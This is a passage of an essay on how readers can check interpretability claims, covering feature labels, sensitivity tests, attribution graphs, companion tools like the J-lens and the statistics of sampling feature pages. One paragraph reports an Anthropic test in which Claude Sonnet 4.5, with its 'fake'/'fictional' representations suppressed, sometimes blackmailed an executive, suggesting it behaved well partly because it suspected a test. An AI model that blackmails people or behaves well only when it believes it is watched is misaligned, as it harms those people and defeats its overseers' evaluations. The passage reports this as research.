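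A visitor to a public site may be the first person to read a feature's label. On Neuronpedia, for example, GPT-4o mini labeled one feature of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, "HTML entities and character references" at the request of an automated account. The label isn't obviously wrong, but a visitor who takes it as a finding is relying on a language model's summary of selected texts, and she may be checking it against those same texts.

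Automated interpretability scoring uses new texts, but those texts are also selected. About half of Bricken and colleagues' test examples came from across the activation intervals, because a purely random sample would contain hardly any active tokens. When they reweighted the examples to match real text, many features' scores fell close to zero. A label with such a low score can still be informative. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 10,000, and its label leads the predicting model to wrongly predict activity on one token in 1,000. The label sounds accurate, yet the false predictions outnumber the real activations ten to one. Bricken and colleagues point out that weighting examples to match real text favours overly restrictive labels, and that a feature can score well when the model predicts zero nearly everywhere. Both weightings are defensible, but they give very different impressions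 of the same features.

### What activating examples leave out

Every sampling method described so far draws on tokens where the feature is active. A reader can count how many of the examples contain the concept, which indicates the feature's specificity, but can't see how often the concept appears without activating the feature, which is needed to judge its sensitivity. Suppose a feature labelled "chess" is active on 1,000 of the 10,000 mentions of chess in a corpus and nowhere else. Every example on its page will concern chess, at every activation strength, and the feature will look perfect. The page will omit the other 90% of mentions because the feature's activation on them is zero.

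To find the misses, someone has to collect texts about chess without using the feature to choose them, then check where the feature is active. Readers can do this on a small scale if a site lets them enter their own text. Bricken and colleagues used programs to do it for a few features. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activation and the program's output was 0.74 for Arabic, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64. They attribute the low base64 figure mostly to the program, which also counted strings of hexadecimal digits, although those have a feature of their own. A low correlation can therefore mean that the test is wrong.

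The task is even harder for abstract concepts. Templeton and colleagues report trouble measuring sensitivity rigorously at scale, because unbiased texts about a concept are hard to produce and because many features may represent something narrower than their pages show. Anthropic researchers soon tried filtering existing datasets for relevant passages, in a post for *Circuits Updates* (2024), the company's collection of preliminary results.

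*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* instead tests features without using labels. For each feature, the researchers collected 15 snippets on which it was active, ten of them the strongest and five sampled with a preference for stronger activations. They gave these to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and asked for new texts of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity is the share of ten new texts on which it is active. Leaving out the label removes one source of confusion, because when a feature is inactive on a text written from a label, the label may be at fault. In early trials, adding automatically generated labels to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

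The method works only if the new texts resemble the old ones. To check this, the researchers mixed 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their features with real activating texts and texts written for other features. People then judged each text without knowing its origin. They called 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's own examples, compared with 83% of the real activating texts, and they called only one of the 62 failed texts unrelated. At least one of the paper's authors was among the raters.

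The main experiment started with 10,000 features from an SAE with about a million, trained on Gemma 2 2B. After the researchers removed rare features and those that failed on their own shortened snippets, 2,061 remained. Most did well on sensitivity. But of the 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Eight features with scores above 0.9 were active on none. The generated texts may explain three of these eight failures, because they began with the words that should have activated the feature, with no context before them. The other five features have clean, easily labelled pages but were not active on any new text of the same kind.

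Only 6% of the high-scoring features failed on half or more of the texts, but the test is lenient in two ways. First, the new texts imitate the snippets, so they test whether a feature responds to more of what is already on its page. A feature labelled "harmful requests" that was active only on requests about explosives could get a perfect score, because all the new texts would concern explosives too. Second, the features tested were the more common and probably simpler ones. In a separate set of 112 smaller SAEs, the researchers excluded features that often failed on their own shortened snippets. They had a good reason, since a feature that needs more context than the snippet provides has not really failed, but the exclusion raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98.

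Sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew. For Gemma 2 2B SAEs, it averaged between 0.92 and 0.94 with about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 with about a million. One possible cause is absorption, in which a narrow feature activates in place of a broader one on some inputs. A mathematics feature might be inactive on a passage about algebra because an algebra feature is active instead. The mathematics feature's page would then contain no algebra, and the reader couldn't tell from the page that it was missing. Earlier research had found that larger SAEs have more interpretable features, as judged by their activating examples, so their pages can look cleaner even though the features fail to activate on more of the relevant text.

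## Letting readers supply their own prompts

A reader has to run algebra through the model herself to discover that a mathematics feature is inactive on algebra. Only some interactive publications let her do that.

### Three degrees of access

In a gallery, the authors choose prompts, compute the results and publish them for readers to click through. Readers can see the details behind each result's summary, but they can't find out what happens on prompts the authors left out.

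A browser of stored examples has a page for every feature or neuron, so readers can choose which to look up. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) built GLUScope, a recent browser for the neurons of newer language models. A neuron in these models combines two numbers for each token, and either can be positive or negative. The four sign combinations sometimes correspond to quite different behaviour, so GLUScope shows example texts for each one and how often it occurs. Readers can then see whether a neat set of examples reflects the neuron's usual behaviour or a rare case, though the texts still come from a collection that someone else chose.

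A live tool lets readers test a feature on their own text. On Neuronpedia, for example, a reader can type a sentence into a feature's dashboard and see where the feature is active.

| Can a reader undo the authors' choice of... | Gallery | Stored browser | Live tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| features? | No | Yes | Yes |
| examples for a feature? | No | Within the stored sample | Yes |
| texts and prompts? | No | No | Yes |
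| model, layer and SAE? | No | No | No |

Even a live tool doesn't solve the problem in the last row. If the SAE has no feature for a London borough, typing the borough's name won't produce one.

Hussein and colleagues present, on one page, examples they wrote themselves, then a searchable map of 16,384 features, and finally an embedded Neuronpedia demo that readers can experiment with. Someone who stops after the first part has seen only the examples the researchers chose to show.

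### Testing a label with new text

Neuronpedia's cat feature has the label "references to cats". A reader can test the label in five steps:

1. Write a clear case, which the label plainly covers: "Our old cat slept on the windowsill all afternoon."
2. Write near misses, which separate the label from a rival. "The hospital booked her a CAT scan" has the word without the animal, and "The tabby purred and licked her paws" has the animal without the word.
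3. Write an unrelated text: "The committee approved the budget in March."
4. Before running anything, write down where the feature will be active in each text, and roughly how strongly compared with the examples on its page.
5. Run the texts and compare.

The label predicts activity in the clear case and the tabby sentence. A rival label, "the word cat", predicts activity in the clear case and the scan sentence. Because both labels predict activity in the clear case, that text mostly confirms that the reader has the right feature open, and the near misses are needed to distinguish the labels. The unrelated text shows whether the feature is active on almost everything. The reader has to make predictions before seeing the results, because someone who has already seen some activity on "CAT scan" can easily decide that it was close enough. Three or four texts are only a start, and scoring a larger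 set requires a rule, fixed in advance, for what counts as a failure.

Templeton and colleagues used much the same reasoning on a feature from the smallest of their three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. They started with a short Python function for adding two numbers, in which someone had misspelled a variable as "rihgt". The feature was active almost continuously from the misspelling onwards. That fits several labels, so they tried similar bugs in two other programming languages, C and Scheme, then typos in ordinary English, then other kinds of faulty code, such as division by zero. Each test rules something out:

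| Possible label | Misspelled name in Python | Similar bug in C or Scheme | Typo in English prose | Division by zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in Python | active | inactive | inactive | active if in Python |
| Typos of any kind | active | active | active | inactive |
| Typos in code | active | active | inactive | inactive |
| Errors in code | active | active | inactive | active |
| *Observed* | active | active | inactive | active |

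Only "errors in code" matches the whole bottom row. The feature was also active on invalid input to a function. The researchers concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code, but said they had not shown that it covers every kind. They suspect that many other features also represent errors.

These are good tests, but the authors chose them, and a sceptic would want others. The feature's top examples include a function named "thisFunctionCrashes", a module named "notAValidPythonModule" and a call to "hahahaICrash". People wrote that code to fail, which suggests a rival label such as "code that looks as if something is wrong with it". To separate the two labels, a reader could try a function called "thisFunctionCrashes" that works. She could also misspell "right" as "rihgt" everywhere in the Python function, so that the code looks wrong but runs. For the opposite case, she could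 try a function called "add" that subtracts, which looks fine but gives the wrong answer. If the feature were active on the first two and inactive on the third, "errors in code" would be the wrong label.

Templeton and colleagues also tested the feature's effect on the model. When they forced it to a high value on correct code, Claude made up an error message. When they forced it to a large negative value on faulty code, Claude predicted the output the code would have given without the bug. When they also added an extra ">>>", which marks the start of a new line of code, to the end of the prompt, Claude rewrote the code correctly. They call this last result delicate because it depends on details of the prompt. Readers would naturally want to check how delicate it is, but they would need to run Claude 3 Sonnet with its internal activity exposed, and only Anthropic can do that.

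### Attribution graphs and the prompts behind them

The choice of prompt matters even more for an attribution graph, because each graph describes a single prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee, et al., 2025) presents a large gallery of these graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

To make a graph for a prompt, the researchers first replace part of the model with something easier to read. They use a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE whose features (30 million here) approximate what the model's neurons compute. The approximation is never exact, so the graph also contains error nodes, which represent whatever the features miss and which nobody can interpret. The researchers keep the attention heads' behaviour as it was on the prompt. They then calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and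 to the output, and drop the weak contributions. Finally, they label the remaining features, group related ones by hand and draw a simplified diagram.

For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the diagram runs from Dallas to Texas to Austin, with a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin. Readers can open the fuller graph behind it in the same interface the researchers use, and can disagree with the researchers' labels or groupings, but they can't request a graph for a prompt about another city.

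The researchers estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for "about a quarter" of the prompts they have tried, though they say the figure is hard to quantify. They acknowledge that the published cases are a biased sample of successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. A reader who opened every graph in the gallery would learn nothing about the prompts that failed.

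The most useful information about how typical the graphs are is a sentence in the introduction, which readers have to take on trust. The people who built the method judged which results were "satisfying", and the rate depends on which prompts they chose to try. The failures are a reason not to assume that the method would explain a reader's own prompt. They aren't evidence that Claude worked differently on those prompts, since a graph can be unreadable because the transcoder lacks the right features.

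The study of rhyming poems has the same ambiguity. In one couplet, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before Claude had written any of the next line, which ended in "rabbit". The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. Either Claude doesn't always plan, or the transcoder misses some of the plans. Claude sometimes plans a rhyme under either explanation, but if the first is correct, the general claim that "Claude plans its rhymes" is false.

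The authors tested their graphs by changing features in the real model, after settling the graphs' labels and groupings. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than the graph alone, but some of the agreement between graphs and experiments is automatic, because the technique holds part of the model at preset values and certain effects within that part are bound to match the graph. The authors therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. These experiments help show that a published mechanism is real, but the authors ran them only on cases they had already selected.

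### Graphs for the reader's own prompts

Two months later, Anthropic released software that makes such graphs for open models, along with some graphs that its researchers had not yet analysed, so those at least can't have been chosen because the analysis went well. On Neuronpedia, a reader can type a prompt and get a graph in a few seconds. Lin (2025) reports in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that users had made almost 5,000 graphs by mid-June, about two weeks after the release.

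*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes software that by default explains the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if a smaller set accounts for 95% of the probability. The reader decides how heavily to prune the resulting graph, clicks on features to see their top activating examples, and groups and labels them. She can then change the features' values to test her explanation. The software handles models of up to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The version on Neuronpedia requires no programming and, when the paper appeared, supported Google's Gemma 2 2B and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B.

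Hanna and colleagues repeated the Dallas case on Gemma 2 2B and found Texas features there too. Before they intervened, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 0.441. They then multiplied the Texas features' activations by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original value. "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 0.303, and "Austin" fell to 0.087. The chart of these results shows the prompt as "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in", which differs from the wording in the text. The difference is probably harmless, and readers can check by running both versions.

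She can also test cities other than Dallas. Suppose she picks twenty American cities at random, leaving out state capitals, and decides in advance to count the graphs with a clear feature for the right state. If eighteen of the graphs have one, the Dallas graph was typical of Gemma on this kind of question, but if only four do, it was a lucky example. A gallery doesn't allow this check, however many graphs it holds, because its authors chose the prompts.

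The work is slow, though. Lindsey and colleagues say that an expert can often identify the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes, but understanding the overall picture usually takes one to two hours. At that rate, fully reading twenty graphs would take 20 to 40 hours. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls manual analysis the bottleneck and tries to automate part of it. Its author runs a set of prompts that vary one concept at a time and groups features by how they respond, an approach close to the near-miss test above.

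A reader in a hurry will rely on the labels that appear when she points at a feature, and those can be wrong. Lin gives the example of a feature labelled as a mix of locations, political words and code under Neuronpedia's older method. Under the newer method, which also uses the output tokens that a feature makes more likely, the label is "cities". A reader might dismiss the feature as noise if she saw the older label but make it a step in the explanation if she saw the newer one.

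### When readers cannot run the model

Neuronpedia displays the published Claude 3.5 Haiku graphs in the same interface as the Gemma ones, but readers can make new graphs only for open models. Anyone with access to Claude can prompt it and read the reply, but only Anthropic can see the internal activity behind it. A reader who doubts a finding about Claude therefore has to look for it in another model and assume that the result also applies to Claude.

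This assumption weakens the check whether the result is positive or negative. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of true claims about a closed model also hold in a small open one, as do 30% of false claims. A reader who starts out 50% confident in a claim should move to 67% if she finds the effect in the open model and to 36% if she doesn't. If a test on the closed model itself came out positive for 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones, a positive result would move her to 95% and a negative one to 5%.

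Lindsey and colleagues found that internal representations shared between languages were more common in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model. A reader who looked for such representations in a small open model and found few would therefore not have contradicted their paper.

### Companion tools in 2026

Anthropic's interpretability paper of July 2026 combines a gallery for Claude with a live tool for other models. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which turns a model's internal activity into a ranked list of words that the activity makes the model more likely to say, now or later. If x is the activity for one token at some layer, the lens gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

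scores = W · norm(J x)

J describes how a small change in x affects the activity in the model's last layer, at that token and later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts. Then norm rescales the result and W converts it into scores, as in the model's own last steps.

The J-lens pairs each direction with a word, so nobody has to write a label, but authors still choose which words to show. A 20-token prompt in a model with 50 layers would give 1,000 ranked lists, and a printed figure has room for only a few. For selected prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the paper has an interactive viewer that shows the lists across tokens and layers. In one example, Claude counts to five after being told to also "introspect deeply", and the lists include "halfway", "thoughts" and "consciousness". Readers can also see that the lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The viewer lets readers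 correct for the choice of words, but the prompts are still selected for them.

Readers have to use open models to try their own prompts. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the paper, announced a code repository and an interactive demo on Neuronpedia. Within days, Neuronpedia had added ten more models and was offering ready-made lenses for 36, the largest being Llama 70B. One of Anthropic's examples asks Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appears in the J-lens, and replacing it with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Neuronpedia asked a Qwen model a similar question and found "spiders" at the top of the lens's list, so this effect is not unique to Claude.

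Other attempts to carry results over have been less successful. Neuronpedia's staff found it easy to overdo such replacements in smaller models. They also tried a natural language autoencoder, another 2026 method from Anthropic, which translates internal activity into sentences. A version for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters worked surprisingly well on simple concepts, but they could not reproduce planning in poetry. The small model may not plan, or the small autoencoder may not be good enough to show it, so the failure is weak evidence about Claude.

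By October 2026, Neuronpedia's front page also listed a viewer for attention heads from Anthropic and the Assistant Axis, a method from Anthropic's fellows programme for keeping a model in its usual character. The Assistant Axis demo avoids the transfer problem because it runs on Llama 70B, the same model its claim is about. Neuronpedia invites readers to try to break the modified model with their own conversations. The list had no tool for *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which studies Claude Sonnet 4.5.

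Companion tools are most useful for checking general claims, such as that intermediate steps of reasoning appear in the J-lens, and least useful for checking claims about what one particular model did. Some of the most consequential findings are about a particular model. In a staged scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an executive, Anthropic reports that the J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written anything. When the researchers suppressed these and related words, Claude sometimes resorted to blackmail, which it otherwise never did in this scenario. A reader can give the same scenario to Llama, but she can't learn from the result whether Claude behaves well only because it suspects a test.

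Anthropic also gave a few outside experts a different kind of access by inviting them to comment on the July paper. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of exchanges with Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers, while the paper was still changing, partly in response to their questions. They could ask questions about the closed model that no one could have answered with a public tool. But they depended on Anthropic for the answers, and Anthropic had chosen whom to invite.

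## How many features a reader must open, and which ones readers open

Most readers will never get an invitation like that. They have a public website and perhaps an hour to explore it. A bad feature can count against a paper only if one of these readers opens its page, which depends on how common bad features are and how readers choose what to open.

Below, a feature is bad if its label does not fit its examples, or if no label would fit them. The calculations assume that the reader judges every page correctly, which is optimistic.

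### The chance of meeting a bad feature

Suppose a share p of an SAE's features is bad and a reader opens n features at random. Each one is good with probability 1 − p, so all n are good with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that she meets at least one bad feature is therefore

P(at least one bad) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of features that are bad | Random features needed for a 95% chance of meeting one |
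|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |

A reader must open roughly 3 divided by p random pages. The size of the SAE makes almost no difference, so at p = 10%, 29 pages are enough whether there are 4,000 features or 34 million. In the invented paper that prints six clean features out of 10,000, half of the rest have no meaning anyone can name. A reader who opened five random pages would have a 97% chance of finding at least one such feature.

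The formula also shows that a short run of good features proves little. If n random features all turn out to be good, the highest plausible share of bad ones, at the same 95% standard, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That share is 45% after five good features, 9.5% after 30, and 1% after 299. A visitor who clicks a "random" button five times and finds only good features can therefore rule out only an SAE in which more than 45% of features are bad.

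Finding one uninterpretable feature refutes only the claim that all features are interpretable, which careful authors do not make. Bricken and colleagues, for example, argue that the typical feature is interpretable, which could still be true if a hundred of the 4,096 features were meaningless.

### Estimating the share of good features

To check a claim about most features, a reader has to count the good ones and allow for chance. Suppose she opens 30 random features and finds 20 good. Her estimate is 67%, but another 30 would probably give a different number. A 95% interval describes this uncertainty. It comes from a procedure that captures the true share in about 95% of samples. One such procedure, the Wilson interval, works reasonably well for small samples:

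[s + z²/2n ± z √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here s is the share of good features in the sample, n is the number of features opened, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If 20 of 30 features are good, the interval runs from about 49% to 81%. So although two thirds of the reader's sample is good, she can't quite rule out that fewer than half of all the features are.

| Good features in the sample | Estimate | 95% interval |
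|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 20 of 30 | 67% | 49% to 81% |
| 200 of 300 | 67% | 61% to 72% |

Opening ten feature pages can be enough to support "most features are good" if nearly all of them are good. If the true share is closer to half, the reader needs to open far more. Estimating the share to within e takes roughly n = 0.96/e² features in the worst case, which is 96 for a margin of ten percentage points and 384 for a margin of five. At two minutes a page, 96 features take about three hours and 384 take about thirteen.

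Dead features increase the number of features a reader must open. In the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, 65% of the features are dead, so a reader drawing from the full list would need about 86 draws to get 30 live ones.

### How far selected features can differ from random ones

The number of pages a reader needs to open also depends on how misleading the paper's selection is. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) give an unusual measurement of this in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, although they were not studying cherry-picking. They trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and looked for the features that mattered most to its behaviour on particular tasks. They call each such set of features, and the connections between them, a circuit.

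Marks and colleagues chose the circuit features by their effect on the output. In one task, the model has to continue a phrase such as "The athlete that the managers like" with a verb that agrees with "athlete", not "managers". The researchers take pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, and ask how much the model's preference between the two verb forms would change if one feature had the activation it has in the other sentence:

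effect of feature a = m(x, with a set to its value in the other sentence) − m(x)

Here x is the original sentence, and m measures the preference, for instance as the difference between the log probabilities of "are" and "is". There are too many features to test one at a time, so the researchers estimate the effects with a linear approximation. Their other task, Bias in Bios, uses a classifier that guesses a person's profession from a short biography. That task has no paired texts, so they estimate the effect of setting each feature to zero.

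The researchers then asked people to rate how interpretable features were on a scale from 0 to 100. Each rater saw the tokens on which a feature was most active, the output tokens that changed most when it was removed, and some example texts with the activations coloured in. They compared random features with the 30 that had the largest estimated effects in each task, and did the same for neurons:

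| How the researchers chose the units | Features, mean rating | Neurons, mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 52.8 | 32.6 |
| Largest effect on verb agreement | 62.3 | 30.2 |
| Largest effect on Bias in Bios | 81.5 | 36.0 |

Circuit features from Bias in Bios scored almost 29 points higher than random features, even though they weren't chosen for interpretability. A paper could therefore show a circuit's most important features for a good scientific reason and still give readers much too high an opinion of the SAE as a whole. The gap depends on the task, and was under ten points for verb agreement. Influential neurons scored about the same as random ones, so greater influence does not always come with higher ratings.

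Marks and colleagues call their raters crowdworkers but recruited them from the Slack channel of ARENA, whose members are machine learning researchers interested in AI safety. They say that recruiting there certainly influenced the results. They also noticed that raters tended to label features by topic and overlook grammar, which may have lowered the scores of the verb-agreement features.

A reader could look for a gap like this by rating some circuit features and some random ones herself. The number she needs in each group is roughly

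n = 2 × (2.8 × s / d)²

where d is the gap between the two averages and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much ratings vary from one feature to the next. The factor 2.8 gives her an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. Marks and colleagues report only averages, so suppose that s is 30 points. She would then need 18 features from each group to detect the Bias in Bios gap. For the verb-agreement gap she would need 157 from each, and that circuit's group contains only 30. An hour or so of careful rating can therefore expose a very flattering selection, but a mildly flattering one would probably escape her.

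### Why visits are not a random sample

These numbers all apply only if the reader picks pages at random, which few visitors have any reason to do. Many will start with the features that the paper links to, which its authors chose. Others will search for something they care about, such as their home town or a famous bridge, which takes them to features with recognisable labels. A reader who arrives through an attribution graph sees features that influenced an output, and Marks and colleagues' ratings suggest that those can be clearer than average.

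A paper's layout also influences which features readers open. Bricken and colleagues recommend that readers of their browser begin with the 4,096-feature dictionary that most of the paper is about. This helps readers check the paper's main claims, but the other 89 dictionaries probably get much less scrutiny as a result.

Visitors pass on what they find, too. Someone who comes across a feature for sarcasm or for flattery may well post a link, and hundreds of other people may then open the same page. A feature that is weakly active on commas gives nobody much reason to post. (A sceptic who posts only the worst pages produces an equally biased sample in the other direction.)

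A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an SAE has 10,000 features, of which 1,000 are bad, and that 1,000 visitors open five pages each, or 5,000 page views in total. Twenty popular pages, all good, are the ones the paper links to or people share. If N is the number of features and V the number of random page views, the expected number of different features opened is

N × [1 − (1 − 1/N)^V]

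| How the 1,000 visitors choose | Different features opened | Bad features opened | Visitors who see a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every view is random | about 3,935 | about 393 | 41% |
| One view in ten is random, the rest go to the popular 20 | about 507 | about 49 | 5% |
| Every view goes to the popular 20 | 20 | 0 | 0% |

The number of visitors is the same in all three rows, so a large audience is not evidence that anyone has checked much.

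In the middle row, visitors have together opened about 500 random pages, enough for a good estimate, but no individual has a useful sample. Visitors have opened an average of half a random page each, and the roughly 50 people who met a bad feature probably saw it alongside four good ones, so each of them could reasonably take it for an exception. Nobody can calculate the estimate unless all the visitors report what they opened, including the pages they found unremarkable.

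Even a single diligent reader can have a smaller sample than she thinks. Bricken and colleagues provide a map of features for readers to explore, in which similar features sit close together. Someone who picks three spots on such a map and opens the ten nearest features at each has opened 30 features, but neighbours resemble one another, so each new page tells her less than a random one would. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size:

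effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of features in each neighbourhood and r measures how alike neighbours are in quality, from 0 (no more than any two features) to 1 (identical). If r is 0.3, her 30 features are worth about 8 random ones.

### Whether readers explore at all

The best-known figure on how readers use interactive news charts comes from Gregor Aisch, a graphics editor at *The New York Times*. FlowingData, a website about data visualisation, reported a talk in which he said that only 10 to 15% of visitors to the paper's interactive visualisations click on anything. The figure was often repeated as a claim that 85% of readers ignore interactive graphics.

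Aisch had measured something much narrower. In *In Defense of Interactive Graphics*, a reply that FlowingData's *Interactive visualization is still alive* (2017) publicized, he explains that the number is the share of readers who clicked one prominent button in a couple of graphics published in 2015. The other 85% may still have studied the chart closely.

Archie Tse, then deputy graphics editor at the same paper, had explained in a 2016 talk why the paper was making fewer interactive graphics. The Mario Blog's *Interactive graphics* (2016) quotes him as saying that "readers just want to scroll", and that designers who hide something behind a tooltip (a box that appears when the reader points at an item) should "assume no one will ever see it". This is an experienced editor's working rule, given without a measurement, but it agrees with Aisch's advice not to hide anything crucial behind a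 click.

In *Storytelling in Information Visualizations* (Boy, Détienne and Fekete, 2015), a short story before an interactive chart did not seem to make people explore the chart more, although the researchers had expected it to. They ran three field experiments on a popular news and opinion site and a visualisation gallery, where some visitors got the story first and others got the chart alone. According to Sarma and Kay's summary in *Tell don't just show*, visitors who got the story spent slightly more time but did not click or point at more things. An interpretability paper also introduces readers to its feature browser. If its readers behave like these visitors, a clear and engaging paper will not by itself lead more of them to look at other features.

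In their own experiment, Sarma and Kay tested what people remember from visualisations. They took four professionally made visualisations and built four versions of each, with or without an explanatory narrative and with or without free exploration of the data. Participants then answered ten true-or-false questions about the content. The narrative raised the chance of a correct answer by about 10 percentage points. Free exploration raised it by 2.3 points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 6.0, so it may have had no effect. The questions tested whether readers had taken in the designer's message, not whether they could find fault with it, and Sarma and Kay mention that interactivity may still be useful to sceptical readers. Even so, their result suggests that many people who read a paper and use its browser will remember mainly what the authors told them.

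None of these studies looked at a feature browser. People who read interpretability papers are likely to be more patient and more technical than visitors to a news site, and many have professional reasons to look further. Neuronpedia counted almost 5,000 user-made attribution graphs by mid-June 2025, so people do use such tools. But the count doesn't show how many different people made the graphs or whether they opened the features inside them, and a few enthusiasts could have made most of them.

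If the newsroom figure did apply, 300 of a paper's 2,000 readers would click on anything in its browser. If each of them opened five feature pages and one view in ten was random, there would be 150 random views. If 10% of features were bad, about 15 of those views would be of a bad feature.

Fifteen views could still be enough if one of those visitors notices a problem and reports it. Aisch describes how a few dedicated readers did this for a *Times* chart of right-wing parties' election results in 20 European countries. The chart had tooltips with the party names and vote shares. Readers from many countries checked the numbers and found so many mistakes that the paper had to issue what he calls a "record number of corrections". He is confident that nobody would have found those errors without the tooltips.

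That is good evidence that showing details is useful even when hardly anyone looks at them, but those readers could check the details against what they already knew. A Dane who follows politics knows which Danish parties are on the right and roughly how they did, so a wrong entry is obvious to her. People who open a feature browser don't already know what feature 7,312 should respond to.

Aisch also gives an example closer in purpose to a feature browser. For a chart of presidential polls, the team had more data than would fit on the page. To avoid cherry-picking, they made it a rule to show the first poll of each president's term. Because even a rule can seem arbitrary, they also let readers page through the entire dataset. They did not expect many readers to do this, and at first they hid the arrows until a reader stumbled on them. Aisch defends the addition because it took little effort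 and makes journalism more open to criticism. He does not mention any reader who found a problem by using it.

### False findings by readers who do explore

A reader who explores freely and opens a great many pages runs into a different difficulty, which is that some of what she finds will be due to chance. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. If a test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, and someone applies it to k patterns that are all mere noise, the chance of at least one false alarm is

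1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

The chance of at least one false alarm follows the same formula as the chance of meeting at least one bad feature. *Odds and Insights* (Sarma, Pu and colleagues, 2024) gives it as about 40% for ten comparisons.

Suppose a reader uses a feature browser to open 40 features that are active on text about doctors, and looks at ten examples of each to see whether any feature responds mainly to male doctors or mainly to female ones. If none does, and each example is equally likely to concern a man or a woman, the chance that nine or more of a given feature's ten examples concern the same sex is about 2%. The chance that this happens for at least one of the 40 features is 58%. The reader is therefore more likely than not to find a feature that seems to show a gender bias. If she posts that feature's page without the other 39, she has accidentally cherry-picked an example, which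 is the problem she was checking the paper for.

*Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) measured how often people make such mistakes. Participants explored datasets with an interactive charting tool and reported what they found. The datasets were artificial, so the researchers knew which patterns were real. More than 60% of the reported insights were false.

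*Human-in-the-loop Data Analytics*, a set of class slides by Garg and Wang (2022), describes the study's design in more detail. The data concerned people's sleep and shopping habits. In a dataset with ten attributes, such as stress and hours of sleep, the researchers built in five real correlations between pairs of attributes and left the rest to chance. Participants thought aloud while they worked, and the researchers recorded their screens and eye movements. A typical report was that people over 55 seemed to sleep less than younger people. On average, each participant wrote down between five and six insights and made about 22 further comparisons without reporting them. If all 28 or so comparisons had been tests of noise at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would have been 76%.

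Even careful readers can reach a false share of 60%. For example, a reader might consider 100 patterns, of which 10 are real. She spots 8 of the real ones but also mistakes 15% of the 90 chance patterns, which is 13 or 14, for real. About 63% of the 21 or 22 findings she reports are then false, because she considered far more chance patterns than real ones.

Zgraggen and colleagues also tried ways of filtering out the false insights. They turned each one into a statistical test, and according to Garg and Wang's slides the results were as follows:

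| How the researchers tested the reported insights | False share of those that passed |
|---|---|
| On the same data | 11% |
| On new data | 4.6% |
| On the same data, with a correction for every comparison made, reported or not | 6% |

Testing on the same data removed most of the false insights but let through about twice as many as the 5% significance level would suggest, because the participant had already picked out the patterns that looked strong in those data. The other two methods both have equivalents in a feature browser. To test on new data, a reader can give a live tool texts that she did not use to form her idea. To apply the correction, she needs a list of every page she opened and every pattern she considered, which few readers keep.

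The 60% figure probably overstates the problem for serious critics. Sarma and colleagues point out that participants were neither rewarded for care nor penalized for errors, so they may have tried to report as much as possible. An interpretability researcher who publicly accuses a paper of cherry-picking risks their reputation if they are wrong. Sarma and colleagues also describe a study by Battle and Heer in which people used a charting tool to answer specific questions, such as which part of an aircraft gets damaged most often. At most 25% of those answers were wrong. Battle and Heer suggest that their participants' greater experience with data and the more focused tasks may explain the difference.

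Sarma and colleagues then ran an experiment that paid participants according to the quality of their decisions. Each participant played a manager who sees sales figures from 20 of the 200 stores in each region and decides which regions are profitable on average. They judged 12, 16 or 20 regions at a time. Participants who saw only a chart with a dot for each store's figures did worse than a statistical test with no correction for multiple comparisons. Those who also saw an interval or curve showing the uncertainty in each region's average did better than the uncorrected test, but not as well as a test with a standard correction. A feature's page is like the dot chart because it shows individual texts, and readers have to guess how far a pattern in them would hold up in others.

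## Whether readers recognise a wrong explanation

If one feature in ten is bad, a reader who opens 29 random pages will almost certainly find a bad one. But she learns from it only if she recognises that it is bad, and pages with wrong explanations often look much like pages with right ones.

### The label comes first

Most dashboards show the label at the top, so readers see the claim before the evidence. They can then easily notice only the evidence that fits the claim.

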